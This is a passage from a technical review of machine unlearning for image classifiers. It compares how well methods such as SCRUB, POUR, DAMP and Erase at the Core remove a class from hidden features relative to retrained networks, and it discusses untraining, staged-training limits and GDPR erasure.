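The networks may also differ. Yong and colleagues trained theirs for 50 passes, and Gao and colleagues trained theirs for up to 200. Cai and colleagues found that missing classes become easier to recognise as retraining proceeds and the network becomes more accurate.

Neither 45 nor 77 percent is therefore a general figure for how much a retrained CIFAR-10 network holds about a class it never saw, so an altered network needs a baseline from the same study, with the same training and probe.

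### How much retrained networks differ from one another

Training is partly random, so even a matched baseline is a single number that could have come out differently. A fairer test is whether an altered network differs from retrained networks by more than they differ from one another. Yong and colleagues tested this by retraining ten CIFAR-10 networks with different random seeds as a reference group, and an eleventh outside that group as a control.

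They compared features mainly with centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X be a table of one network's features, with a row for each image, and let Y be the same table for another network. After subtracting the average from each column,

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖).

Each entry of XXᵀ corresponds to a pair of images and is large when the network gives them similar features. The numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two networks' matrices and adds up the products, and the denominator scales the result so that its maximum is 1. CKA therefore compares which images have similar features in each network. Rotating all the features of one network does not change CKA.

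With one feature per network, CKA is the squared correlation between the two features. If one network gives four photographs the values 1, 1, −1 and −1, and another gives them 1, 0, 0 and −1, their CKA is 0.5.

Yong and colleagues also measured the direction in which the features move. They averaged the features of the forgotten images in the original network, in the altered network and in a retrained one. The cosine between the move from original to altered and the move from original to retrained is 1 if both go the same way. They did the same for the retained images. The table gives their results, with the range that they found among the ten retrained networks in the top row:

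| Network | CKA, forgotten images | CKA, retained images | Direction, forgotten images | Direction, retained images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| range among retrained | 0.777 to 0.836 | 0.914 to 0.936 | 0.934 to 0.960 | 0.439 to 0.654 |
| retrained control | 0.800 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.543 |
| original | 0.580 | 0.916 | | |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 0.891 | 0.849 | 0.064 |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 0.915 | 0.816 | 0.401 |
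| SSD | 0.603 | 0.897 | 0.884 | −0.336 |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.819 | 0.925 | −0.280 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.443 | 0.750 | 0.884 | −0.281 |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0.786 | 0.767 | 0.278 |
| UNSIR | 0.017 | 0.044 | 0.703 | 0.144 |

On forgotten images, SSD and the two POUR methods ended up only slightly closer to retrained networks than the original network was, and the other four methods ended up farther away.

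Ten networks give only a rough estimate of the normal range, so Yong and colleagues resampled them 10,000 times and computed a new range each time. They call a difference "detected" if the altered network falls outside the range in at least 95 percent of the resamples. At most 5 percent counts as "no signature", and anything in between is "inconclusive". They applied this rule to the four measures in the table and to two further CKA scores, one for the part of the features along the direction of retraining and one for the rest. For the seven methods, 40 of the 42 results were "detected". The two exceptions were POUR-P's results on retained images. The control had no signature on five measures and was inconclusive on the sixth.

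Yong and colleagues treat a network outside the range as different from retrained ones in a way that chance in training does not explain. They insist that a network inside the range has only passed these particular tests, which does not prove complete forgetting or privacy.

A detected difference isn't necessarily a remnant of the class, either. UNSIR's low scores come largely from the general damage it does to the network. SCRUB falls outside the range on every measure, although the linear probe found hardly more of the class in SCRUB's features than in a retrained network's.

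CKA on the forgotten images can disagree with a probe because CKA compares how airplanes are arranged among themselves, not how far they are from ships. The last section described a network that adds the same vector to the features of every forgotten image, which makes the class easy to separate. CKA subtracts the average features, which cancels the added vector, so CKA on those images alone would be 1, its maximum.

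The direction measure would detect the step, but it has its own weakness. Both moves start from the original network's average, so any two networks whose averages end up far from it will seem to have moved in similar directions. Suppose the original average is (10, 0), a retrained network's is (3, 1) and an altered network's is (2, −3). The cosine between the two moves is 0.88, although the cosine between the new averages is only 0.26. The high values in the table for forgotten images are therefore weaker evidence of similarity than they appear.

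On retained images, the original network's CKA of 0.916 is already within the range for retrained networks, so removal methods had little to correct. Most made it worse anyway. SCRUB moved these images' average features 4.6 times as far as retraining did, and partly in the opposite direction.

Retraining the ten networks took just under an hour on one graphics processor. That is little time for a benchmark, but the networks cover only one forgotten class and one type of network. On CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and larger networks, Yong and colleagues used a single retrained reference. They found similar mismatches but treat those results as qualitative. The ten networks also shared pretraining on CIFAR-100, which may have made them more alike than networks with independent random starts. A wider range across the networks would have produced fewer detections, but it would have to be much wider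 to include SSD's 0.603.

### Relearning from five photographs

To find out whether the differences matter in practice, Yong and colleagues fine-tuned several networks on just five images of the forgotten class. They counted the passes through those images until the network recognised at least 90 percent of the class's test images:

| Network | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Accuracy on retained classes at that point (%) |
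|---|---|---|---|
| retrained | 7 of 10 | 44 to 48 | 35.9 to 57.7 |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25 to 35 | 79.1 to 82.6 |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15 to 16 | 76.8 to 78.0 |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4 to 5 | 0 |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | | |

SCRUB's network had zero accuracy on the retained classes, so it probably labelled almost every image as the forgotten class. Its fast recovery is therefore not evidence either way about memory. Training only on airplanes encourages any network to overuse that label, and the retrained networks also lost much of their accuracy on the other classes by the time they reached 90 percent on airplanes. SSD and POUR-D recovered faster and kept far more accuracy on the other classes, which is hard to explain by a general bias toward the airplane label.

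The samples are small but still provide some evidence. If SSD's networks were no faster than retrained ones, all three would beat all ten retrained networks by chance only once in 286 times. Under the same assumption for POUR-D, its networks would take the top two places among 13 about once in 26 times. Both calculations assume independent runs, and runs that started from the same original network would provide less evidence than independent ones. The runs also cover only one class and, at most, a few choices of five photographs.

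The result for Amnesiac shows why this test isn't enough on its own. None of its three networks recovered, yet the linear probe recognised airplanes far more often in its features than in a retrained network's. Relearning speed depends on the last layer as well as the features, because fine-tuning takes longer when a method has pushed the class's logit very low. Five images may also be too few to find a direction that can be found with 5,000 labelled ones.

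### ImageNet and new tasks

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, compared features on a much larger scale. They removed 100 randomly chosen classes from a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and later as many as 300. They then tested the features on other datasets, including Office-Home (65 kinds of everyday object) and CUB (200 bird species). A nearest-neighbour classifier assigned each test image a class by majority vote among the five labelled images with the most similar features.

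One of the methods, pseudo-labelling, is close to the output interventions in earlier sections. It labels each forgotten image with the retained class to which the original network gives the highest probability, then trains on those labels without any retained images. DUCK instead moves the features of each forgotten image toward the average of the nearest other class. The first four columns of figures give accuracy in percent:

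| Network | Forgotten classes | Retained classes | Everyday objects | Birds | CKA with retrained network, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 76.1 | 76.5 | 80.3 | 43.4 | 0.821 |
| retrained | 0.0 | 75.6 | 77.3 | 36.9 | 1 |
| pseudo-labelling | 1.0 | 76.9 | 80.3 | 43.3 | 0.847 |
| DUCK | 0.9 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 39.0 | 0.832 |
| fine-tuning | 10.5 | 76.0 | 78.4 | 39.0 | 0.790 |
| SCRUB | 1.1 | 65.7 | 74.7 | 42.2 | 0.638 |
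| Saliency Unlearn | 9.3 | 19.1 | 38.5 | 8.0 | 0.080 |

Pseudo-labelling closely matches retraining in its outputs and took 30 minutes instead of 78 hours, but the resulting features differ. Retraining without the 100 classes lowered the network's accuracy on birds by 6.5 points, presumably because training on some of those classes had helped it tell birds apart. Pseudo-labelling lowered it by 0.1 points and left accuracy on everyday objects exactly the same as the original network's. The altered network thus kept abilities that a retrained one did not have, though the test did not cover the removed classes themselves.

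Saliency Unlearn, which ran without retained images here, ruined the network, so its low CKA reflects collapsed features rather than clean removal of the classes.

Kim and colleagues also base much of their case on the finding that every altered network's features were more similar to the original network's than to the retrained network's, which they take as a failure to forget. That criterion is too strict, because an altered network starts from the original's weights, whereas their retrained ResNet-50 started from random ones. One would expect the altered network to stay closer to the original even after a thorough removal. They also used only one retrained network. The CKA of 1 in the table compares that network with itself, and a second retrained network might have scored no higher than the 0.847 of pseudo-labelling. They give no reference range like the one Yong and colleagues computed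 for CIFAR-10, and producing one would take 78 hours per network.

Removing randomly chosen classes is also an easy test, as Kim and colleagues point out. The original and retrained ImageNet networks had a CKA of 0.88 before anyone removed a class from the original, probably because the remaining 900 classes included close matches for most of the missing ones. Kim and colleagues therefore devised a harder test that removes the ImageNet classes most similar to those in the new task. For the bird dataset, these are the 100 classes whose average features are closest to those of the birds. Few close matches remain, and the features of the original and retrained networks differ more.

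In this version, the outputs of pseudo-labelling and DUCK continued to match retraining as the number of removed classes rose from 100 to 300, but their features matched it less and less. Kim and colleagues also compared the nearest neighbours of an image of an everyday object related to the removed classes. The neighbours in the pseudo-labelled network resembled those in the original, while those in the retrained network were different.

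When retraining would take too much compute, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring how far the unlearned model's features have moved from the original model's. With random classes, this measure could be badly misleading, because a correctly retrained network's features would still be 88 percent similar to the original's, and the collapsed networks would appear to have forgotten the most.

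## What does it take to remove the class from the hidden layers?

Random labels and Saliency Unlearn stop a network from predicting a class but leave features that a new last layer can still use to recognise it. Choosing more carefully which weights to change might fix this. Saliency Unlearn already updates only the half of the weights with the largest gradients on the forgotten images. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether the choice of weights matters.

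### Changing different weights

Habbati and colleagues removed single classes from ResNet-18 networks, testing ten classes from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three random seeds per class. Every run trained the network for ten passes, with random labels on the forgotten images and true labels on the retained ones. The runs differed only in which weights could change: the half that Saliency Unlearn selects, a random half, a half chosen by squared gradients (the Fisher mask), or all of them.

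Besides a linear probe, the study used prototype recovery. This test averages the features of five photographs of the forgotten class and checks whether other photographs of the class lie closer to that average than to those of the other classes. It gave these results, in percent:

| Weights that could change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| saliency half | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| random half | 93.9 | 26.7 |
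| Fisher half | 93.4 | 25.6 |
| all | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| (retrained network) | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| (untrained network) | 25.5 | 22.4 |

The choice of weights made almost no difference, at most 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100 with the linear probe. The saliency mask also depended little on the class. Masks for two different classes overlapped about as much as a class's mask overlapped with one computed from retained images.

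On CIFAR-100, the altered networks resemble retrained ones when measured by prototype recovery, but differ from them under a linear probe. The probe recognised the forgotten class 92.5 percent of the time after Saliency Unlearn and 87.4 percent after retraining. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 98.0 and 91.8 percent. Some of these gaps may come from the training schedule, since the original networks trained for 182 passes and the retrained ones for 40.

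Habbati and colleagues attribute the similar results to where the gradients are largest. On CIFAR-10, about 92 percent of the squared gradient for forgotten images falls in the last two of the network's four blocks and the last layer, so every mask acts mainly there. But those layers also hold about 94 percent of a ResNet-18's weights, so the figure doesn't show unusual concentration.

A more informative follow-up experiment froze the fourth block and the last layer and trained only the earlier layers, which hold about a quarter of the weights. Output accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0 and 4 percent, but the probe recognised the class 96.8 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 92.2 percent on CIFAR-100. The class therefore stayed separable whether the early or the late layers changed.

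Whether fine-tuning removes the class from the features therefore depends mainly on what the training rewards. Random labels specify only the outputs, and a network can produce those without mixing cars with other classes in its features. Which layers were updated did affect prototype recovery on CIFAR-100, which was 59.0 percent when only the early layers changed. If prototype recovery had been the only test, the late updates would have appeared to remove the class thoroughly.

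### Tying the last layer to the features

Gao and colleagues prevent training from removing the class by adjusting only the last layer's weights. Their class-mean classifier computes the average features of each class, subtracts the average over all classes and scales the result to length 1. It uses these vectors as the last layer's weights. An existing removal method trains the rest of the network for one pass through the data while these weights stay fixed, and the operator then recomputes them. The method requires images of both the forgotten and the retained classes.

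In the earlier three-class illustration of neural collapse, cars had features (0, 1), and a removal method could hide them by reversing the automobile weight vector. A class-mean classifier rules that out because it computes its weights from the class averages. If training instead moves every car halfway toward the trucks, to (−0.43, 0.25), the automobile average moves too, and the recomputed last layer gives a car a logit of 0.43 for automobile and 0.33 for truck. The network still recognises cars, so training has to mix their features with those of other classes to lower its accuracy on them.

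The table shows accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-10 class, in percent, averaged over the ten choices of class:

| Method | Probe, ordinary last layer | Probe, class-mean classifier | Own output, class-mean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| random labels | 92.5 | 85.7 | 80.7 |
| Saliency Unlearn | 92.6 | 84.7 | 78.1 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 68.0 | 54.5 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 60.7 | 33.8 |
| UNSIR | 85.3 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

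With an ordinary last layer, every method reduced output accuracy to 0.5 percent or less. With a class-mean classifier, most methods leave it much higher. UNSIR does best, at 12.9 percent, while keeping 91.8 percent accuracy on the retained classes. The operator could remove the remaining accuracy by deleting the class's output, but the probe would still score 31.2 percent.

Gao and colleagues write that class-mean classifiers "consistently" bring the probe's score below its score on a retrained network. On CIFAR-10, the probe scores 77.4 percent on the retrained network and higher with random labels and Saliency Unlearn. When 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes are removed, only UNSIR brings the probe below its score on the retrained network.

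For some methods, the comparison also changes both the classifier and the learning rate. With the class-mean classifier, random labels and Saliency Unlearn used 20 times their earlier learning rate on CIFAR-10, and SCRUB used 50 times. Only NegGrad+ and UNSIR kept the same rate. The probe's score barely changed for NegGrad+ but fell by 54 points for UNSIR, so the benefit of the class-mean classifier depends heavily on the removal method.

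### Projecting out the class's direction

Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, start from the same geometry but remove a direction from the features. Their method has two versions. POUR-P multiplies the features by

P = I − w_f w_fᵀ / ‖w_f‖²,

where w_f is the forgotten class's weight vector and I is the identity matrix. This subtracts the part of the features that lies along w_f. It requires no images if the weights are available. Otherwise, the average features of the forgotten class can take the place of w_f.

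In the three-class plane, the projection moves the class means as follows:

| Class | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| automobile | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| truck | (−0.87, −0.5) | (−0.87, 0) |
| ship | (0.87, −0.5) | (0.87, 0) |

Le and colleagues prove that, under neural collapse, the projection keeps the remaining class means in their symmetric arrangement, with one class fewer. It moves cars to the origin, where every retained class gets the same logit and therefore the same probability. Le and colleagues call this complete forgetting and describe the projection as "provably optimal". But a retrained network labels most cars as trucks instead of giving the retained classes equal probabilities.

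In this symmetric case, the projection changes the retained logits exactly as Baumhauer and colleagues' normalising filter does. Once the operator deletes the automobile output, the probabilities therefore match those from rescaling.

POUR-P also leaves cars separable. In the projected plane, they are at the origin, a distance of 0.87 from both trucks and ships. A new last layer can recognise them by giving automobile a positive bias smaller than the logits of real trucks and ships. This fits the high probe score that Yong and colleagues measured for POUR-P.

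POUR-D extends the change to the earlier layers. It fine-tunes them to minimise the squared distance between their features for each forgotten image and the original network's projected features for that image. It uses only images of the forgotten class, which helps when the other training data are no longer available.

On CIFAR-10, POUR-D reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.4 percent and on the retained classes from 94.5 to 92.9 percent. It brought the features only slightly closer to those of a retrained network. Their CKA similarity on forgotten images rose from 0.26 to 0.31, whereas fine-tuning on retained images raised it to 0.63. On CIFAR-100, POUR-D lowered this similarity from 0.60 to 0.57 and retained accuracy from 77.7 to 73.4 percent. Le and colleagues also combine the CKA values for forgotten and retained images into one score, which was 0.68 for the unaltered CIFAR-100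 model and 0.65 after POUR-D.

The proofs also depend on how symmetric the weight vectors are. As evidence of symmetry, Le and colleagues show that the average angle between the vectors is close to the ideal. But any k vectors of equal length that sum to zero have an average pairwise cosine of exactly −1/(k − 1), even if they are unevenly spaced. The spread of the angles would be a better test.

In CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the projection works without any photographs. Le and colleagues projected the text vector for a class name out of the image features. When they did this for goldfish, accuracy on that class fell from 94 to 14 percent, and accuracy on the other ImageNet classes rose slightly.

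### Editing several layers without training

*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* presents DAMP, a method that applies projections throughout the network. DAMP divides the network into five stages and edits the weights that receive each stage's output. It needs images of all the classes to compute their average features at every stage, but it doesn't need gradient steps.

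DAMP first takes the forgotten class's average and subtracts the part that a combination of the retained classes' averages can reproduce. It treats the remainder as specific to the forgotten class. Suppose the forgotten class is cars and a stage has three features, the first for wheels and the second for height. Trucks average (1, 1, 0), ships (0, 1, 0), cats (0, 0, 0) and cars (1, 0, 2). Trucks minus ships gives (1, 0, 0), which reproduces the wheel part of the car average. The remainder is (0, 0, 2), so DAMP targets only the third feature for removal. Projecting out the whole car average would also remove part of the wheel feature, which the network needs for trucks.

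If q is the remainder scaled to length 1, the next layer's weights W become

W′ = W (I − α q qᵀ).

The strength α depends on how well a linear probe separates the forgotten class from the others at that stage, and on depth:

α = (2 × probe accuracy − 1) × stage / 5.

When probe accuracy is 0.95 at stage 4, α is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the next layer keeps 28 percent of its sensitivity to q. When accuracy is 0.70 at stage 1, α is 0.08. Early edits are weaker because early layers mostly compute features that many classes share.

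Even a complete edit would leave cars at (1, 0) in the first two features, where a probe could still pick them out. A probe could also do this in a network trained without cars. In this respect, DAMP's aim is closer to retraining than the aim of a method that tries to make cars unrecognisable.

On a ResNet-18, DAMP reduced accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-10 class to zero, with 86.2 percent accuracy on the retained classes, compared with 86.0 percent for retraining. Deleting the class's output gave 86.8 percent, so the argument for using DAMP depends on how it changes the hidden features. The paper measures this change with a selectivity score, which is the drop in how well a probe separates the forgotten class minus the drop in a probe's accuracy on the retained classes. In a five-layer network with cats and dogs removed, DAMP scored higher than earlier methods and closer to retraining.

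The method can fail when the retained classes outnumber a layer's features. When it removed ten Tiny-ImageNet classes from the five-layer network, retained accuracy fell from 54.8 to 34.7 percent, while a ResNet-18 lost only 1.2 points. The small network's last layer receives 128 features, and the averages of the 190 retained classes can span all 128 dimensions. The true remainder is then zero, and the computed one may be little more than rounding error, so the edit could remove arbitrary directions. A ResNet-18 avoids this problem because it has 512 features, more than 190 averages can span.

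In some experiments, α was also raised by hand, by 3 at every stage for a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet. Since the formula gives values between 0 and 1, α would then lie between 3 and 4. The factor 1 − α would be between −2 and −3, so the edit would reverse the network's response to q and make it two to three times as strong. This can suppress a class without removing the information.

### Training the features at every depth

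*Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) trains the features directly. It attaches a small branch of extra layers to each of the first three blocks of a ResNet-50 and applies two losses to each branch and to the network's final features. One is ordinary cross-entropy on retained images. The other pulls the features of forgotten images toward those of retained ones, with more weight on deeper layers. The operator therefore needs both the forgotten and the retained training images. The branches are not needed after training.

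For the pulling loss, every feature vector is scaled to length 1. The loss averages −z_i · z_j / τ over all pairs of a forgotten image i and a retained image j, where τ is a constant. Because this expression is linear in each vector, the average simplifies to

−(average forgotten vector) · (average retained vector) / τ.

The loss as written pulls every forgotten image toward the same overall average. Unlike retraining, it doesn't pull car images toward trucks in particular. Any preference for similar classes must come from features the classes share.

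The main experiment removed 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The table gives accuracy in percent, the absolute value of IDI, the information difference index, and CKA with the original network on forgotten images:

| Network | Forgotten classes | Retained classes | IDI | CKA with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 76.1 | 76.5 | 1 | 1 |
| retrained | 0.0 | 77.6 | 0 | 0.86 |
| DELETE | 1.2 | 77.2 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
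| pulling loss on final features only | 0.0 | 75.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Erase at the Core | 0.0 | 73.8 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

DELETE, which trains toward the rescaled probabilities, nearly matches retraining on accuracy but leaves almost three quarters of the excess class information in the hidden layers. Erase at the Core removes nearly all of it but lowers accuracy on the retained classes by 2.7 points relative to the original network. On CIFAR-100, with ten classes removed, accuracy on the retained classes fell by only 0.5 points, but the information difference index (IDI) was 0.29.

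The branches also limit how far the features move. Without them, the IDI was −0.23, so the network held less information about the forgotten classes than a retrained one. Even with the branches and a low IDI, the features can still differ from a retrained network's in other ways. A nearest-neighbour test on bird species scored 43.0 percent with the original features, 40.9 after retraining and 45.0 after Erase at the Core.

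### Damage to similar classes

Removing a direction from the features harms the other classes to the extent that they rely on it. If all weight vectors have length 1, projecting out the automobile vector reduces the squared distance between the truck and cat vectors by

(cos(truck, automobile) − cos(cat, automobile))².

Under perfect neural collapse, the two cosines are equal and nothing is lost. If they are instead 0.6 and −0.2, and the cosine between truck and cat is −0.2, the squared distance between truck and cat falls from 2.4 to 1.76, a loss of 27 percent. This happens because the direction that separates cars from cats also helps to separate trucks from cats.

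POUR's results on image segmentation, which labels every pixel, are consistent with this. The measure is the overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent, averaged over the retained classes:

| Removed class | Overlap for that class before removal | Loss on retained classes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 93.6 | 7.4 |
| dog | 91.0 | 6.3 |
| bottle | 78.9 | 2.5 |
| chair | 38.9 | 1.6 |
| bicycle | 41.3 | 1.4 |

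Cats and dogs resemble each other and several other animals in the dataset, whereas bottles don't closely resemble any other class. The network also recognised cats and dogs best to begin with, which may explain part of the difference. Losses for each retained class would show whether the damage is mainly to classes that resemble the removed one.

### Going below the retrained level

Some of these methods are meant to leave less information about the class than a network retrained without it holds, rather than to imitate that network. Gao and colleagues treat a lower probe score as an improvement and suggest that methods could outperform retraining if their features transferred less well to the missing class. With UNSIR and a class-mean classifier, the probe recognises less than half as many of the forgotten images as it does in a retrained network. Someone with access to the weights could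 use that gap to tell that the operator had suppressed a class.

The two goals can also conflict within a single evaluation. Lee and colleagues combine nine measures into a score that rewards low similarity to the original network, and Erase at the Core gets 85.8 out of 100. By the same formula, the retrained network would get 57.3, because its features remain similar to the original's. Saliency Unlearn scores higher than the retrained network, at 59.6, even though its accuracy on the retained classes fell to 35.9 percent.

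A low probe score is a sensible target if the aim is to make a prohibited category hard to recognise, even for someone who retrains the last layer. If the aim is to undo the effect of particular training data, the target is the probe score of a network retrained without that data, and a method's score can be too high or too low.

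## When is changing the outputs enough?

Whether changing the outputs is enough depends on the operator's goal and on how much of the model other people can see. Some operators only want to stop a product from naming a class, for example because a new policy prohibits it. Others want to hide that the model trained on the class, to remove the influence of particular photographs, or to make the model unable to recognise the class.

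### From labels to weights

Deleting the output is enough if the only aim is to stop a product from naming a class. A user who sees only the predicted label will not see "automobile" after rescaling, an edit that removes the class from the last layer, or fine-tuning toward tilted targets. Rescaling has the fewest side effects, because it cannot lower accuracy on the other classes. Fine-tuning can lower it, as it did for maple trees when Wang and colleagues removed willow trees.

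A network's labels can still reveal that it was trained on the removed class. Suppose networks retrained without cars label 80 percent of car photographs as trucks, but a filtered network labels only 70 percent that way. With 1,000 photographs, the sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points, so an examiner could detect the gap unless retrained networks differ from one another by as much.

Probabilities reveal more, and may help a user recognise the removed class. Suppose real trucks usually get a truck probability above 0.95, while rescaling gives cars about 0.50 for truck and 0.30 for ship. A user with some labelled photographs could learn that this mixture usually means a car. Removing the automobile output from the last layer gives the same probabilities, so it has the same weakness. A tilted target of 0.857 for truck makes cars harder to pick out. Fine-tuning toward such targets also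 seems to hide past training better in large networks, although published attacks can still distinguish the fine-tuned model from a retrained one.

If a network's logits always add up to zero, a deleted logit can be calculated from the ones that remain, unless the operator subtracts the average of the retained weight vectors from each of those vectors and does the same with the biases. Fine-tuning can leave a trace of the opposite sign. Because the tilted probabilities sum to one, plain gradient steps keep the sum of the logits at zero while pushing a car's automobile logit down, say from 9 to −9. If the operator then deletes that output, the other nine logits add up to 9, whereas a retrained network's would add up to about zero. Subtracting the averages removes this trace too.

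Someone who has the weights can undo an output filter or a last-layer edit, if necessary by training a new last layer. Fine-tuning toward tilted targets changes the features, but it is unclear how much protection this gives. Even a network retrained without the class can have features that separate it, so no change to the outputs can stop a user with the weights from making the model name the class again.

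### Removing data and removing an ability

Removing the influence of certain photographs is a different goal from removing what they taught the model. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose separate names for the two. Untraining removes the effect of having trained on a given set of examples, S, so the result should be indistinguishable from a model trained on everything except S. Unlearning aims to remove the whole concept that S represents, so the result should match a model that never trained on any example of that concept, including examples outside S.

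Untraining may barely change a model's answers. One way to see this is the memorisation score of an example x:

mem(x) = P(correct on x after training with x) − P(correct on x after training without x).

The probabilities are over repeated training runs, and "correct" means matching the label in the training data. An ordinary photograph of a car might score 0.96 − 0.95 = 0.01, because the network can learn to label it from the other cars. A cat mislabelled as a chair might score 0.90, because a network would be unlikely to call it a chair without training on that label. Untraining the ordinary car photograph requires almost no change to the model, but using that one photograph to unlearn cars requires a large change.

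When the operator removes a whole class, the two goals coincide, as long as S contains every example of the class. This is easy to ensure in CIFAR-10, where the labels identify every example, but in a face-recognition system some of a person's photographs may be filed under another name. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when they received only some of the corrupted examples. An output filter suppresses the person's name on every image, including photographs the operator never found, but leaves the influence of all the person's photographs in the weights.

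The right test also depends on the goal. A failed membership inference attack on the deleted photographs is some evidence of untraining. But the model may also have learned the concept from other examples, so Triantafillou and colleagues consider the attack the wrong test when the aim is to remove a dangerous behaviour.

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect a model during training, so untraining a single photograph becomes almost unnecessary. But the guarantee weakens as the number of photographs to be untrained grows. Suppose adding or removing one photograph can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. For a person with 400 photographs, the standard bound is e^40, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, which is too large to be useful.

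Untraining and unlearning, as defined here, both take a retrained model as the target, and that model's features may still separate cars from other classes using what it learned from trucks and ships. Neither therefore requires a model to be unable to recognise the class. Triantafillou and colleagues leave general capabilities such as detecting edges out of their definition, because many kinds of examples teach them and there is no obvious set to delete. Anyone who wants a network that cannot recognise cars faces a similar problem with the ability to detect wheels. Concept erasure, a related field, comes closer to this aim because some of its methods guarantee that no linear classifier can find a concept in the features, whether or not the result resembles a retrained model.

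### Is there a single retrained model to match?

Modern models often train in stages, each on different data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that this undermines retraining as a standard for unlearning. They study "local" methods, which use only gradients computed on the data to be forgotten and ignore the order of the earlier stages.

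Their theorem concerns linear regression with more parameters than examples. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, so their final weights differ by some amount Δ. Both then forget the same k examples by gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the error on those examples. Each step changes the difference to

new Δ = (I + M) Δ, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX,

where I is the identity matrix, X contains the forgotten examples and η is the step size. The correct answers for the examples cancel because they are the same for both models. Any part of Δ that affects predictions on the forgotten examples therefore grows exponentially. If M multiplies that part by 0.1, a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.2 after 50 steps and 138 after 100. Eventually the two models' predictions are so far apart that no single retrained model can be close to both.

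Yu and colleagues found a similar effect in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model in four stages, on following instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics and refusing unsafe requests. They varied when the refusal stage came, then made the model unlearn the refusals. The table shows how far the average log probability of a refusal fell after one pass of gradient ascent:

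| Model | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

All five models forgot the refusals most slowly when they had just learned them, and one became more likely to refuse. With two other local methods, forgetting was also slowest for newly learned refusals in eight of ten cases. The order of the stages also affected other abilities. In some models, the change in accuracy on school mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

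Yu and colleagues conclude that, after staged training, no unlearning method can ignore the training history, use only the forgotten data, and match retraining all at once.

This result has limited bearing on class removal. Most of the image classifiers in these studies learned all their classes together, in one stage. TREW also trains on retained images, which puts it outside the theorem. DELETE uses only images of the forgotten class, so it is a local method, and someone could apply it to a network that had trained in stages. But DELETE trains toward a target instead of increasing the error without limit. In the linear model, gradient descent toward a fixed target gives

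new Δ = (I − M) Δ.

With small steps, the part of the difference that affects the forgotten examples now shrinks. In the earlier example, it would fall from 0.01 to about 0.00005 after 50 steps. The rest of Δ stays the same, so the models still differ, but training does not increase the difference. This assumes that both models have the same targets. But DELETE computes its targets from each model's own outputs, and for a very confident model, rescaling can turn tiny differences in those outputs into large differences in the targets.

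One reply to Yu and colleagues is to compare the altered model with a population of retrained models, as Yong and colleagues did, instead of requiring it to match a single one. Yong and colleagues present this comparison as a diagnostic for benchmarks, not as a "universal axiom" for all unlearning. If the original model was trained in stages, an operator who knows their order can repeat it without the forgotten data. Otherwise, the population would have to include models trained in several orders, which widens the range of results that pass the test. Even with a wide range, prolonged gradient ascent in the linear model would eventually fail for at least one of the two models, because exponential growth would take it outside the range. The comparison is also impractical if retraining even one model costs too much.

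### Erasure in data protection law

Baumhauer and colleagues left legal scholars to decide whether their filter is adequate for the right to be forgotten, which is set out in Article 17 of the GDPR. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists exceptions to this right, including freedom of expression, legal claims and scientific research. Article 17 does not mention trained models, so whether it applies to a model depends largely on whether the model contains personal data.

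According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone obtaining personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant, given all the means they are reasonably likely to use. If using the model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to that use.

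An output filter protects mainly against attacks that query the model. The EDPB notes that measures on a model's outputs may not reduce the risk of direct extraction by someone who has the model. Regulators should consider that risk too, although they may require less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one. Passing a test against a known attack is evidence of resistance to that attack only. Suppressing a class is therefore not enough to show that a model with public weights is anonymous.

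A face recogniser with one class per person is probably not anonymous to begin with. The EDPB says that models designed to provide personal data about the people in their training data cannot be considered anonymous.

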